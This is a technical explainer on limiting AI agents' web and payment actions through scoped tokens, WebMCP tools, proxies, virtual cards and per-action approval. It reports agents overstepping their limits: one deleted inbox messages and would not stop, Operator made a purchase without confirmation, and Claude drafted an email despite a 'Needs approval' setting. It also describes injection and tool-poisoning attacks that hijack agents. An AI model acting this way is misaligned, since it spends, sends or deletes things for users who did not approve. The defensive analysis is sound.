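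CELLMATE doesn't check WebSocket traffic. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that a page and its server can keep exchanging messages, as in a chat or a shared document. The messages often use a format that only the site's own code understands, and a single edit may be one of many small changes. So an agent restricted to reading a shared document might still be able to edit it if the site sends edits over a WebSocket.

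Some permitted requests do more than their names suggest. For example, a GitLab comment containing `/close` may close an issue even though the policy allows only comments, so the policy would have to check the comment's text as well as the request's address. Unlike SOPGuard, CELLMATE doesn't track where data came from, so it wouldn't detect private mail in a permitted comment.

Finally, the session cookie remains just as powerful, because the limits exist only in the browser. CELLMATE assumes that the agent can't change browser settings, open developer tools or read files on the computer, and that no other extension interferes with requests. A company can enforce much of this through Chrome's administrative policies. With a scoped key, the service itself refuses a forbidden request, wherever it comes from.

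### WebMCP: functions that a website declares

Software outside the page can use a sitemap to interpret a site's requests. WebMCP, a proposal led by engineers at Google and Microsoft, lets the page offer named functions, called tools, that a browser agent can call without having to work out what each button does. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for web developers, describes this as more reliable than clicking and typing, where the agent can misinterpret any step.

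WebMCP is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its tools have a similar form, but it is not a version of that protocol. A WebMCP tool is JavaScript that runs in the open page and uses the user's logged-in session, whereas an MCP server usually needs its own credential to reach a service.

For Task A, a code-hosting site could offer a tool like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
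  name: "post_comment",
  description: "Post a comment on an issue in this repository",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      issue: { type: "integer" },
      text: { type: "string" }
    },
    required: ["issue", "text"]
  },
  async execute({ issue, text }) {
    return await postComment(issue, text);
  }
});
```

When the page loads, this code registers the tool with the browser. The agent gets a list of the page's tools from the browser, chooses `post_comment`, and supplies an issue number and some text. The browser passes the call to the page, which posts the comment and returns the result. A checker can now compare the tool's name and the issue number with the user's grant.

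Shops have begun to use WebMCP. Search Engine Journal reports that in August 2026 Shopify, which hosts online shops, made ten tools available on every shop that uses its standard template system. One of them, `proceed_to_checkout`, takes the customer to the checkout with the current cart but doesn't complete the purchase. In Task B, an agent that used only these tools could find a coffee maker and put it in the cart, leaving the user to check the total and pay. This stopping point is useful, but Shopify chose it, and another shop could offer a tool that places the order.

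Shopify's change suggests that websites may adopt named functions faster than Meng and colleagues expected. They doubted that sites would soon offer MCP tools for important operations, and noted that most sites took about two decades to adopt encryption. A company that hosts many shops can add WebMCP tools to all of them at once. It could do the same with an agent sitemap if it had a reason to.

### Where WebMCP works, and who objects

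WebMCP is still experimental. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. That could change because, according to minutes W3C (2026) published in June, the group was moving the proposal to a working group, where W3C develops its standards.

An unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, describes support for WebMCP as of 5 November 2026. Chrome, from version 149, and Edge, from version 150, were running origin trials, which let websites try an unfinished browser feature with real visitors. ChatGPT's desktop app supported WebMCP, and Brave was experimenting with it. Google had announced in May that Gemini in Chrome would support it "soon", according to Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026). The Chrome trial may produce little evidence about security because, according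 to its notice, *Intent to Experiment*, it aims to learn how well the interface suits shopping and office work and to measure usage and delays.

Apple's Safari team formally opposed the proposal in June. The team argued that a page which confuses agents has flawed HTML, and that fixing the HTML would also help people who use screen readers. Grigsby (2026) supports this argument in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. The team also doubts that tools are as reliable as they appear. Its statement, reproduced in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, quotes the specification's admission that there is "no guarantee" a tool's declared intent matches its behaviour, so a tool called `preview_order` could place the order.

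The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, discussed the proposal through the summer. In discussions recorded in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer working on WebMCP, argued that most of the security objections apply to any agent on the web. An agent can put private data into an ordinary form too, and no function in a web page can prevent that. One reviewer agreed but said that building WebMCP into browsers would make matters worse if the problems remained unsolved. Farolino noted in a later comment that the group had taken no formal position by August.

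Both arguments have some force for someone who has to limit an agent. Named tools are an improvement on clicks because they give a checker something definite to approve or refuse. But WebMCP doesn't supply the checker, which leaves open who decides which tools an agent may call.

### Permissions and consent

WebMCP's built-in permissions control which pages can offer tools and which other origins can use them. By default, a page and its same-origin frames can register tools, but a frame from another origin can't unless the page allows it. A site can also let selected origins use a tool, or turn the feature off. The site's developer controls these settings, and they don't let a user permit `post_comment` but refuse `delete_repository`.

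Developers can also attach hints to a tool. Chrome for Developers (2026) explains three of them in its security guidance for websites:

- `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that doesn't change anything.
- `consequentialHint` marks an action that is significant or hard to reverse, such as a payment, so that the agent or the browser can ask the user to confirm it.
- `untrustedContentHint` marks a tool whose results may include text from strangers.

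In Task A, a tool that reads issues should carry the last of these hints, because strangers can open issues. None of the hints blocks anything by itself. A malicious site can omit or falsify them, and a careless developer can forget them. In separate guidance for companies that build agents, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends assuming that a tool changes something unless the site clearly states otherwise.

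The draft specification also includes a function, `requestUserInteraction()`, that lets a tool ask the user for input while it runs. Who should ask for consent is still unsettled. In December 2025, the group discussed special permissions for destructive actions and how to avoid prompting the user twice for the same action, according to minutes from W3C (2025). Chrome's guidance still described consent as an open discussion in September 2026.

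For now, each agent's developer makes its own rules. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT needs the user's permission before it interacts with a website, and asks for confirmation before making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions or sending messages. Another check before each tool call covers the tool and the information it would receive. The user can open a list of the page's tools, see which of them can make changes, and turn site tools off. OpenAI doesn't describe a setting that allows one tool on a site and blocks another.

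Developers of ordinary MCP agents have the same problem. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on consent for MCP tools, points out that the protocol has no way to limit a user's approval to particular parameters. A user who approves a `place_order` tool for a $35 coffee maker may also be approving it for a $350 one, unless the agent's program adds its own limit.

### An agent can fall back to clicking

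A WebMCP tool gives an agent another way to perform an action but doesn't block the existing ways. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use its regular browsing functions if a page doesn't offer a suitable tool. A site can't limit such an agent to reading by offering only read-only tools, because the agent may still be able to click buttons that change things. During the W3C review, one member of the architecture group found that the proposal barely specified how this fallback should work.

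The user therefore needs a control that covers clicks as well as tools. A browser could let an agent read pages and call approved tools but refuse its clicks and keystrokes. The restricted sessions that Google's engineers have proposed might eventually support this, if they include a way to call tools. Alternatively, an extension like CELLMATE could check the requests sent from the page, since a tool that posts a comment normally has to send one, just as a button does. Nobody has published a test of such an extension with these tools.

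Anyone who relies on tools to limit an agent should use a spare account to test whether it falls back to the page's buttons. They can ask the agent to do something the page has a button for but no tool for, such as closing an issue, and see whether it does.

### When another script changes the tools

Many pages run scripts from several companies, for example to show advertisements or count visitors. The browser treats these scripts as part of the page, so the same-origin policy doesn't separate them from the site's own code. Such a script may be able to remove the site's tools or register misleading ones. In Task B, it could replace the shop's `add_to_cart` with a tool of the same name that adds a more expensive coffee maker.

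*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied attacks that manipulate tools while a page is running. Some attacks presented a tool in a way that led the agent to hand over data. These attacks are hard to notice because the agent still carries on with the user's task. The paper recommends recording when each tool was registered, setting clear rules for removing tools, and requiring user authorisation for sensitive inputs.

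Lee and Chang (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, tested a defence that ties each tool to whoever registered it. The browser issues a cryptographically protected credential for the tool, which another script would need to remove or replace it. In their tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks that removed or overwrote tools from 100 percent to zero. A separate language model, which can't call any tools, checks tool descriptions and results for injected instructions. A shop that registers a dishonest tool in its own name would still hold a valid credential for it.

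## Tokens that carry their own limits

Someone who holds a GitHub token for ten repositories can't turn it into a token for one. The owner has to create another on GitHub's settings page. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, points out that OAuth has the same limitation because only the authorisation server can narrow a token's scopes. To delegate part of its work to another agent, an agent must therefore ask the server for a new token. *CAPMAS* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, objects to the delay this adds at every step.

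A capability token is a credential that itself specifies the action it permits, the resource it applies to and the conditions of use. With the kinds described here, a holder can also derive a weaker token without contacting the issuer. This is called attenuation, and it can only reduce rights. An agent with a token for $50 at one shop could give a helper agent a token for $10 at the same shop, but couldn't make one for $60.

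### How a macaroon works

The best-known design is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in *Macaroons* (2014). It relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short string that serves as a signature. Nobody can produce the right signature without the key, or work out the key from the message and its signature.

The service that issues the macaroon keeps a root key `K` secret and chooses an identifier `id`. It then computes the first signature:

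```text
sig0 = HMAC(K, id)
```

Each added condition (the paper calls it a caveat) produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

```text
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, condition1)
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, condition2)
```

The macaroon contains the identifier, the conditions in readable text and only the latest signature. Anyone who holds the version ending in `sig1` can add a second condition. When a request arrives, the service uses the identifier to find `K`, recomputes the signature and compares it with the one in the macaroon. It then checks every condition against the request and refuses the request if any condition fails.

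Suppose an agent holds the version ending in `sig2` and wants to remove the second condition. It needs `sig1`, which the macaroon no longer contains. It would have to run HMAC backwards to recover `sig1` from `sig2`, or have `K` to compute `sig1` from the beginning. Changing "at most $50" to "at most $500" fails for the same reason. The agent can add "at most $500" as a further condition, but the $50 condition still applies.

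This protection works only if the agent has never held the earlier version of the token, so the user's software has to add the conditions first and give the agent only the resulting token.

*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally analyzes the security of macaroons. Macaroons are also fast. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC and 458 for an RSA signature, a common public-key method. This speed makes it practical for a service to issue macaroons that last only a few seconds.

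### Four conditions for Task B

Suppose a payment service that works with many shops has issued a macaroon for the user's account. Before the agent starts, the user's software adds four conditions:

```text
shop = kitchen-shop
total <= 50.00 USD
time < 2026-12-01T15:00:00Z
use_once = 7f3a
```

The payment service can check three of these with the macaroon and the request alone, but the last requires a stored record.

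| Condition | What the service compares it with | Does it need a stored record? |
|---|---|---|
| One shop | The shop requesting payment | No |
| At most $50 | The amount requested | No |
| Expires in an hour | The service's clock | No |
| One use | A list of labels already used | Yes |

The service allows only one order by storing the macaroon's random label, `7f3a`, when it accepts the first order and refusing any later order with the same label. It has to check and store the label in a single step, or two orders sent at the same moment could both succeed. A count stored in the macaroon would not work, because the agent could copy the macaroon before placing an order and then use the copy. The service also can't recognise used macaroons by their signatures, because the agent could add a meaningless condition and get a new signature.

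*AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, divides the work similarly. Its signed tokens contain the permitted action, the resource, an expiry and an initial number of calls, and software can check the signature without contacting the issuer. A gateway tracks revoked tokens and remaining calls. When an agent passes on its rights, the new token can't have more calls or a later expiry than the original. That rule alone would let an agent with five calls give five to each of three helpers, so the gateway also has to count all their calls against the same limit.

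### Conditions that need someone else's proof

A macaroon can also contain a third-party condition, which makes it useless without a separate proof from somebody other than the service. In Task B, the proof could come from an app on the user's phone that asks for approval. The user's software creates a new secret key, `R`, and encrypts it twice:

```text
for_app     = Encrypt(app_key, R + "the user approves")
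for_service = Encrypt(sig4, R)
sig5        = HMAC(sig4, for_service + for_app)
```

Only the app can open the first copy. The payment service can open the second because it can recalculate `sig4`, the signature after the first four conditions. The purchase then works as follows:

1. The agent fills the basket and sends `for_app` to the app.
2. The app opens it, finds `R` and the requirement, and asks the user.
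3. If the user agrees, the app uses `R` as the root key for a second macaroon, which serves as the proof. It can add conditions of its own, such as an expiry in two minutes and a total of exactly $43.20.
4. The agent's software ties the proof to the main macaroon by hashing their signatures together, then sends both with the order.
5. The payment service opens its copy of `R` and uses it to check the proof.

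The payment service doesn't need an arrangement with the company that makes the app. Tying the two macaroons together stops a dishonest recipient from reusing the proof with another macaroon. The exact total also matters, because without it the agent could get approval for a $20 order and then place one for $50.

### Checking a token without its issuer

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because the check requires the root key, and anyone with the root key can forge macaroons. This is fine for a payment service that checks its own tokens, but awkward if fifty independent shops each need to check them.

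Public-key signatures solve this problem because the issuer signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Biscuit is a token format that uses them. *Vouchsafe* (2026), which proposes another system for offline checks, describes a Biscuit token as a series of signed blocks containing facts, rules and checks in a small logic language. Each block comes with a new key for signing the next, so a holder can add restrictions offline.

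UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network) identifies each holder by a public key. A holder passes on some of their rights by signing a new token for the next holder and linking it to the earlier one. The service follows the links back to the resource's owner and checks that no token in the chain grants more than the one before it.

| | Macaroon | Biscuit | UCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | The service that issued it | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Anyone with the public keys in the chain |
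| How a holder narrows it | Adds a condition and computes a new HMAC | Adds a signed block | Signs a narrower token for the next holder |
| Can a thief use a copy? | Yes, within its conditions | Yes, within its conditions | Only with the holder's private key |

Offline checking doesn't help with the one-use condition in Task B. If a token were valid at two shops and each checked it offline, each would accept it once. To prevent this, the shops would have to consult a shared record of used tokens for every order, so the check would no longer be offline.

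### Proposals for AI agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a token that the user signs to authorise a particular agent. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard many websites use for login. The user first registers the agent with an identity provider, then signs a delegation token that refers to both the user's identity and the agent's. The token can list limits, an expiry time and an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.

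For purchases, South and colleagues recommend having the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit, instead of putting the card number in the agent's prompt and telling the agent to keep to a budget. A language model could turn the user's plain-English limits into formal rules for the user to review. Ordinary software would then enforce limits on resources even if an attacker tricked the agent.

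South and colleagues left the accuracy of that translation to future work. In later tests of CELLMATE, models sometimes chose the wrong policies or limits, which suggests that the user's review is necessary.

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers longer chains, in which one agent delegates work to another, which may delegate to a third. Giving each of them the same API key would break the principle of least privilege. The paper suggests a Delegation Capability Token, based on macaroons or Biscuit, that would attach conditions to the credential for a resource. In its example, the token lets an agent read one Google Drive folder and do nothing else. Each agent in the chain could add restrictions before passing the token on.

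The paper presents this token as an illustration and doesn't report a test of it. It also proposes automatic circuit breakers that would invalidate every token in a chain if one agent behaved suspiciously. That would be useful, but services would have to look up which tokens had been revoked, losing some of the benefit of offline checking.

These proposals also depend on every service and tool the agent uses. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) says that the service layer must be able to validate capabilities and that tools must use only system functions that recognise them. An agent with a narrow token for one folder and an unrestricted command line could read the folder's contents through the command line, without using the token.

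A capability token would add little to Task A if a single agent does the work. GitHub issues the key and checks it, so nobody needs to derive another. *AIP* accepts that OAuth remains the better choice when a person logs in to services within a single domain, because it is mature and widely supported. The case for capability tokens is stronger when several agents share a job, or when the user wants a limit that the issuer's settings page doesn't offer. In the second case, the service still has to interpret the limit and check it.

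### Payment tokens with a maximum amount

Payment companies have begun to offer tokens with some of the limits in Task B. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a Shared Payment Token, which lets a seller charge a stored payment method without receiving the card number. It works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until it expires. The settings for Task B, in the format from Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, would look like this:

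```text
seller_details[network_business_profile]=SHOP_PROFILE
usage_limits[currency]=usd
usage_limits[max_amount]=5000
usage_limits[expires_at]=ONE_HOUR_FROM_NOW
```

The amount is in cents. Stripe's record of each token includes the amount the seller has already taken, according to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*. The $50 limit therefore applies to the total of all payments made with that token, so a second $49 order would fail. Two $24 orders could still succeed, because the settings don't limit the number of payments.

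Stripe has "the agent" set the maximum, which is a possible weakness. In practice, "the agent" means software using the Stripe account of the business that runs the agent. Stripe also tells the agent to match the maximum to the order's total. This stops a seller from charging more than the agreed price, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from paying for a $400 order. For Task B, ordinary code should take the limit from the user's confirmed instructions and refuse to create a token for more than $50. The model should not be able to change that limit or use the Stripe account's secret key.

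A Shared Payment Token is less flexible than a macaroon, since it refers to a record that Stripe keeps, and Stripe's documentation doesn't describe a way for sellers to derive a weaker token from it. But because Stripe keeps the record, the agent's software can easily revoke the token at any time, after which the seller can't create a payment with it.

Stripe's documentation labels the feature a private preview, so a user can't expect every shop that uses Stripe to accept these tokens. Two billing platforms have added support. Lago's *Shared payment tokens* says the platform lets Stripe reject a payment when a token has expired or reached its limit, and Orb's *Stripe shared payment tokens* tells customers to ask for the feature. This shows some adoption by software companies, but not how many purchases use the tokens.

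### Signed purchase mandates

A payment token specifies how much the shop may charge, but the shop may also want evidence that the user wanted the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. According to AP2's documentation, existing payment systems are designed on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

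Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user can approve a set of limits in advance and let the agent finish the purchase alone. Task B would work like this:

1. The agent prepares two open mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They contain limits such as the product, the shop and the $50 maximum, because the exact order doesn't exist yet.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows the limits to the user and obtains a signature.
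3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that particular order.
5. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandates against the user's limits. If they match, it releases a payment credential.
6. The shop checks the purchase mandates, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order.

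All of these checks must run in ordinary code, even if the shop uses an AI agent to talk to customers. Each open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still leaves the agent enough time.

The rule against repeated purchases is weaker. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but only the agent has to follow this rule, so a hijacked agent can ignore it. The company that supplies the payment details could enforce the rule by recording which open mandates have already led to a payment.

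*Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that AP2 caps the user's loss but can't verify the quality of the work, hold a payment until the work is done, or reverse a payment. If the shop sends the wrong coffee maker, the signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the user still has to get a refund from the shop or the card company.

The rules may change before many shops adopt them. Version 0.2 of AP2 added purchases without the user present, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a working group at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, will develop AP2 further, along with a Mastercard system for recording what users have approved. Members from Mastercard and Visa lead the group. McConvey's *Ant International,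 Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the payment company Ant International was working with Visa and Mastercard to make the various agent protocols compatible.

Shops, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange details of what a consumer authorised an agent to do, so a bank that receives an ordinary card payment usually can't compare it with a mandate. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way to share this information.

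### Keeping the cookie in a proxy

A browser agent can't use a macaroon on a website that accepts only its own session cookies. Birgisson and colleagues suggested that websites could create their cookies as macaroons. A browser could then add conditions before sending a cookie, for example so that it works only from one network address and only for a few seconds. An agentic browser could use the same method to give its agent a cookie that only allows it to read issues. But the website would have to create such cookies and check their conditions, and a user can't make it do either.

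The user can instead keep the cookie in a proxy and give the agent a capability token that only the proxy accepts. For Task A, the token's conditions might be:

```text
site = code-host.example
repository = OWNER/REPO
action in {read_issue, create_comment}
comments <= 1
time < 2026-12-01T15:00:00Z
```

The user logs in to the website through the proxy, and the agent's browser starts without cookies. When the agent opens an issue, its browser sends the request and the token to the proxy. The proxy checks the conditions, removes the token, adds the real cookie and forwards the request. If the website replies with a new cookie, the proxy keeps it and sends only the page to the agent. The proxy also counts the comments and refuses a second one.

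With CELLMATE, the cookie stays in the browser where the agent works, so the user has to make sure the agent can't copy it. A proxy on another computer removes that risk, but it still needs a list much like CELLMATE's sitemap to determine which requests create comments.

The proxy must also refuse requests that could create a new way into the account, such as adding an API key, changing the password or inviting another user. Otherwise a hijacked agent could use one permitted request to get a credential that works without the proxy. A list of allowed actions, like the one in the token above, blocks all such requests.

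Most traffic between a browser and a website is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it before it can check anything. This requires the agent's browser to accept a certificate from the proxy, and it lets whoever runs the proxy read the pages and use the accounts. If one proxy holds sessions for a whole company, a break-in there could do more damage than hijacking a single agent. Some websites also end a session if it moves to a different computer or network, so the user should log in through the proxy from the start.

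For one comment, all this is far more work than creating a GitHub token. A proxy makes more sense for an agent that regularly uses an important website with no suitable API.

### A single-use card capped at $50

Task B has a much easier solution that already works at ordinary shops. Some banks and card companies let customers create virtual cards, which are card numbers with their own limits. The user can create a single-use card capped at $50 and let the agent enter its number at the checkout. The shop treats it like any other card, and the card issuer refuses the payment if the amount is over $50 or the card has already been used.

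The issuer makes this decision on its own computers, so the limit holds even if the browser is hijacked, the agent clicks the wrong button, or a page shows it a false price. A thief who steals the card number could spend at most $50, and only by using the card before the agent does.

This works only if the agent has no other way to pay. The user should have the agent check out as a guest or use a shop account without saved cards, gift balances or a pay-later option. Some issuers can also lock a card to one shop. But the issuer usually doesn't receive the basket contents or the delivery address, so the agent could still buy the wrong product or send it to a stranger.

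Some ordinary shop practices can cause trouble with single-use cards. A shop may make a small test charge before charging for the order, or split the order into two deliveries and charge for each. The later charge may fail, depending on the issuer's rules. The final charge can also differ from the amount the issuer first approved, so the user may want to ask whether the $50 limit applies to both. Refunds to a closed card may take longer to arrive.

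### Theft, revocation and badly written conditions

Macaroons are bearer credentials, like cookies, so anyone who steals the macaroon for Task B can use it until it expires. Its four conditions limit the shop, price, time and number of uses, but not the product or the delivery address. A thief could therefore order $50 worth of anything from the shop and have it delivered to their own home. If two more conditions limited the product to the coffee maker and delivery to the user's address, the thief could do little except order the coffee maker for the user.

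Birgisson and colleagues also describe a condition that requires a signature from a particular private key. Like proof of possession in OAuth, it stops a thief who has only a copy of the token, but not an attacker who controls the agent's program. In that case, the other conditions have to limit the damage.

Revoking a macaroon takes more planning than revoking an ordinary key. If the service stores a separate root key for each macaroon, deleting that key revokes the macaroon and everything derived from it, but the service has to maintain a database of those keys. A third-party condition could instead require recent proof that the user hasn't withdrawn permission, which requires another message. A service that does neither has to rely on a short expiry. A one-hour expiry may be acceptable for an agent buying a coffee maker, but an agent that works every night needs a revocation method that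 takes effect immediately.

The owner may also not know which tokens exist. GitHub can list the tokens it has issued, but a service can't list macaroons that agents derived without contacting it. If one of five helper agents misbehaves and nobody recorded its token, the owner may have to revoke the original token and interrupt all five.

Badly written conditions can be hard to notice. A service that follows the macaroon rules refuses any request whose token contains a condition it doesn't recognise, so a misspelling such as `totel <= 50` only blocks the purchase. But a vague condition can allow too much. For example, `price <= 50` might not include delivery, and a rule that accepts any shop whose name begins with `kitchen-shop` would also accept `kitchen-shop-deals`, which somebody else might own.

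A condition can also become inadequate when the service changes after the user has written it. Birgisson and colleagues imagine a storage service that offers only reading and later adds deletion. Earlier macaroons might not restrict operations, because reading was the only one, so they would also permit deletion. The service can avoid this by refusing deletion unless a newer macaroon explicitly allows it, or by including a version number in each macaroon's conditions.

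These mistakes are more likely because macaroons have no common standard. Madden (2024), in a presentation on using macaroons with OAuth, gives the missing standard as a reason not to use them, and calls the library that serves as an unofficial standard "quirky". He also describes conditions that reuse familiar OAuth fields such as scope, audience and expiry. Reusing them avoids some confusion, but a shop would still have to define what counts towards the $50.

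## Asking the user before an action

A token can limit the agent in Task A to one comment, but it can't ensure that the comment is polite or true. Per-action approval lets the user judge that by making the agent wait until the user has read the comment and approved it. The designer of the approval system has to choose which actions need approval, how to detect them, what the user sees, how to limit each approval to the action the user reviewed, and when the approval expires.

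### Which actions need approval

Asking the user is worth the interruption when the agent is about to do something hard to undo, spend money or write to others in the user's name. In Task A, the agent can read issues freely but should ask before it posts. In Task B, it can search the shop and fill a basket but should ask before it places the order.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) sorts actions into four categories that people outside the software industry can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The last is easy to forget because reading changes nothing, but an agent that has read a bank statement can leak it later. Actions that widen access, such as creating an API key or inviting another user, also need approval.

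### What detects the action

Letting the agent decide when to ask is risky. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists financial transactions among the actions that require explicit confirmation, but AARP describes an early failure in which Operator went ahead and spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

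Code outside the model is more dependable when an action has a name, because the agent program can hold every call to `create_comment` until the user answers. Someone still has to list the tools that need approval, and an agent may have hundreds of tools. Yan built a proxy in which a language model assigns each tool to categories based on its name and description. In a simulation of rules that blocked one category at a time, the proxy let through 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4 percent of the others. The simulation used ordinary descriptions, but a malicious server could write a misleading one. For the two or three tools in Task A, the user can make the list by hand.

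### Chrome's three confirmations

A browser agent's clicks have no such names, so Google combined code with a model's judgement. As Parker described the design in December 2025, Chrome's agent asks the user at three points:

- **Opening a sensitive site**, such as a bank or a site with medical information. Chrome compares the address with a fixed list.
- **Signing in through Google Password Manager.** The browser supplies the password, and the model has no direct access to it.
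- **Completing a purchase, sending a message or doing something else of consequence.** A model has to recognise that the agent has reached this step.

The list's result doesn't depend on what a page contains, although the list may omit a small clinic's website. The sign-in check is also hard to bypass, because the agent can't log in without the password manager. But the check has no effect on a site where the user is already logged in, which is the usual situation in Task A.

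The agent relies only on the model's judgement to pause before posting the comment or buying the coffee maker. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions, but it could fail to recognise an unfamiliar checkout or a one-click order button. When it does pause, it either asks for permission or leaves the last step to the user. The second option is safer because the user then reads the shop's own page. Chrome's User Alignment Critic also checks each action, but it doesn't replace the user's confirmation.

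### What the person sees

An API call is easy to show because it already specifies what will happen. Before the agent posts its comment, ordinary code can display the exact parameters:

```text
Operation:   create_comment
Repository:  OWNER/REPO
Issue:       12
Text:        Thanks. I can reproduce this and will fix it on Friday.
```

GitHub will receive these same values, so the user approves the exact comment that will be posted. The display should include the full text, since a summary could leave out a link in the last line.

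A browser agent's next action may be only `click(846, 512)`, so some component has to translate it into a description such as "post this comment" before the user can judge it. If the agent's own model writes the description, an injected instruction can make it false, and the user may approve a thank-you note while the text box contains something else. It is better to have code copy the text box's contents and the button's label from the page, and better still to hold the browser's outgoing request and show the user its contents, which an extension like CELLMATE could do.

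The page can also change while the user is deciding. Suppose the agent in Task B reaches a checkout with a total of $43.20 and asks for approval. The user approves twenty minutes later, after a discount has ended and the total has risen to $56. The button is still in the same position, so the agent clicks it. A hostile script could also wait for the approval request and then swap the product.

After the user approves a purchase, the browser should read the total again and cancel the click if anything has changed. The total could still change in the short time between this second reading and the click. A shop can prevent an order from going through at a changed total if its API accepts an expected total with the order and rejects the order when the real total differs.

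### Tying the answer to one action

A user's approval of one order shouldn't cover the next one. In the Biometric Update opinion article *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes an employee named Emily who wants an AI assistant to request access to a dashboard. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action. The service checks the request against this record and accepts a matching request only once. Emily has to confirm again if the agent is to request access to a different dashboard.

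For Task B, the record might look like this:

```text
approval_id:  91c2
agent:        shopping-agent
action:       place_order
product:      coffee-maker-1234
quantity:     1
total:        43.20 USD
deliver_to:   usual-address
expires:      12:10
```

The enforcement point keeps the record where the agent can't edit it. Just before forwarding the order, it extracts the same fields from the real request and compares them with the record. If any value differs, it asks the user again. After accepting the order, it marks the approval as used. This also makes it safe to retry if the shop's reply is lost. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number and doesn't create a second request.

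An approval record is only as reliable as the description entered in it. *Janus* (2026) presents a system that ties each approval to the proposal the approver was asked about, and tests it on a language model that handles loans. An approver that always said yes let through 41 loans that the model had declared as outside its mandate, and the system's automatic check refused all of them. But the system paid seven loans whose declarations understated the request, because it doesn't compare declarations with their source. Code should therefore fill in the record from the request itself, not from the agent's account of it.

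### When the answer expires

An approval should expire when the agent uses it, or when the facts shown on the screen may have changed. Ten minutes is a reasonable limit for an approval that depends on a price. An approval to post a comment can last longer, although somebody else may answer the issue in the meantime.

Some products keep permissions for much longer. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one of them, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it, and anyone who reopened that session from the app's history could use the permission again. They also surveyed 21 research designs, of which only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

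### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action or, in the older side panel, presents a plan for approval. In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, Claude reviews its own actions for safety and asks the user only when needed. The third mode skips all approvals and runs no automatic check, though some rules apply in every mode.

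OpenAI applies one set of confirmation rules to ChatGPT's site tools and its other browser tasks. The two companies' published rules compare as follows.

| Action | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | Depends on the mode | Asks |
| Buy something | Refuses | Asks |
| Delete something permanently | Asks in every mode | Asks |
| Change permissions | Asks in every mode | Asks |

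Claude in Chrome therefore can't finish Task B, and the user has to place the order. In Task A, posting a comment isn't on Anthropic's list of actions that always need permission, so in automatic mode the agent may do it without asking. In manual mode, the user can approve a single action or, in the newer panel, choose "Allow all for this website". A user who chooses "Allow all" to get one comment posted may also be allowing the agent to close issues.

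These rules change. Anthropic previously prohibited permanent deletion, and OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, used to refuse logins. According to Notebookcheck, a separate model now checks whether a login page looks like phishing, and then the browser stops and shows a form where the user enters the password. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the company's coding agent, Codex, asks before it uses each app on a person's computer. However, the user can choose "Always allow", which covers far more than one action.

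When Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and later said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail freely. The agent might still have paused before sending an email, but the user couldn't set a stricter rule.

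### Whether people read the requests

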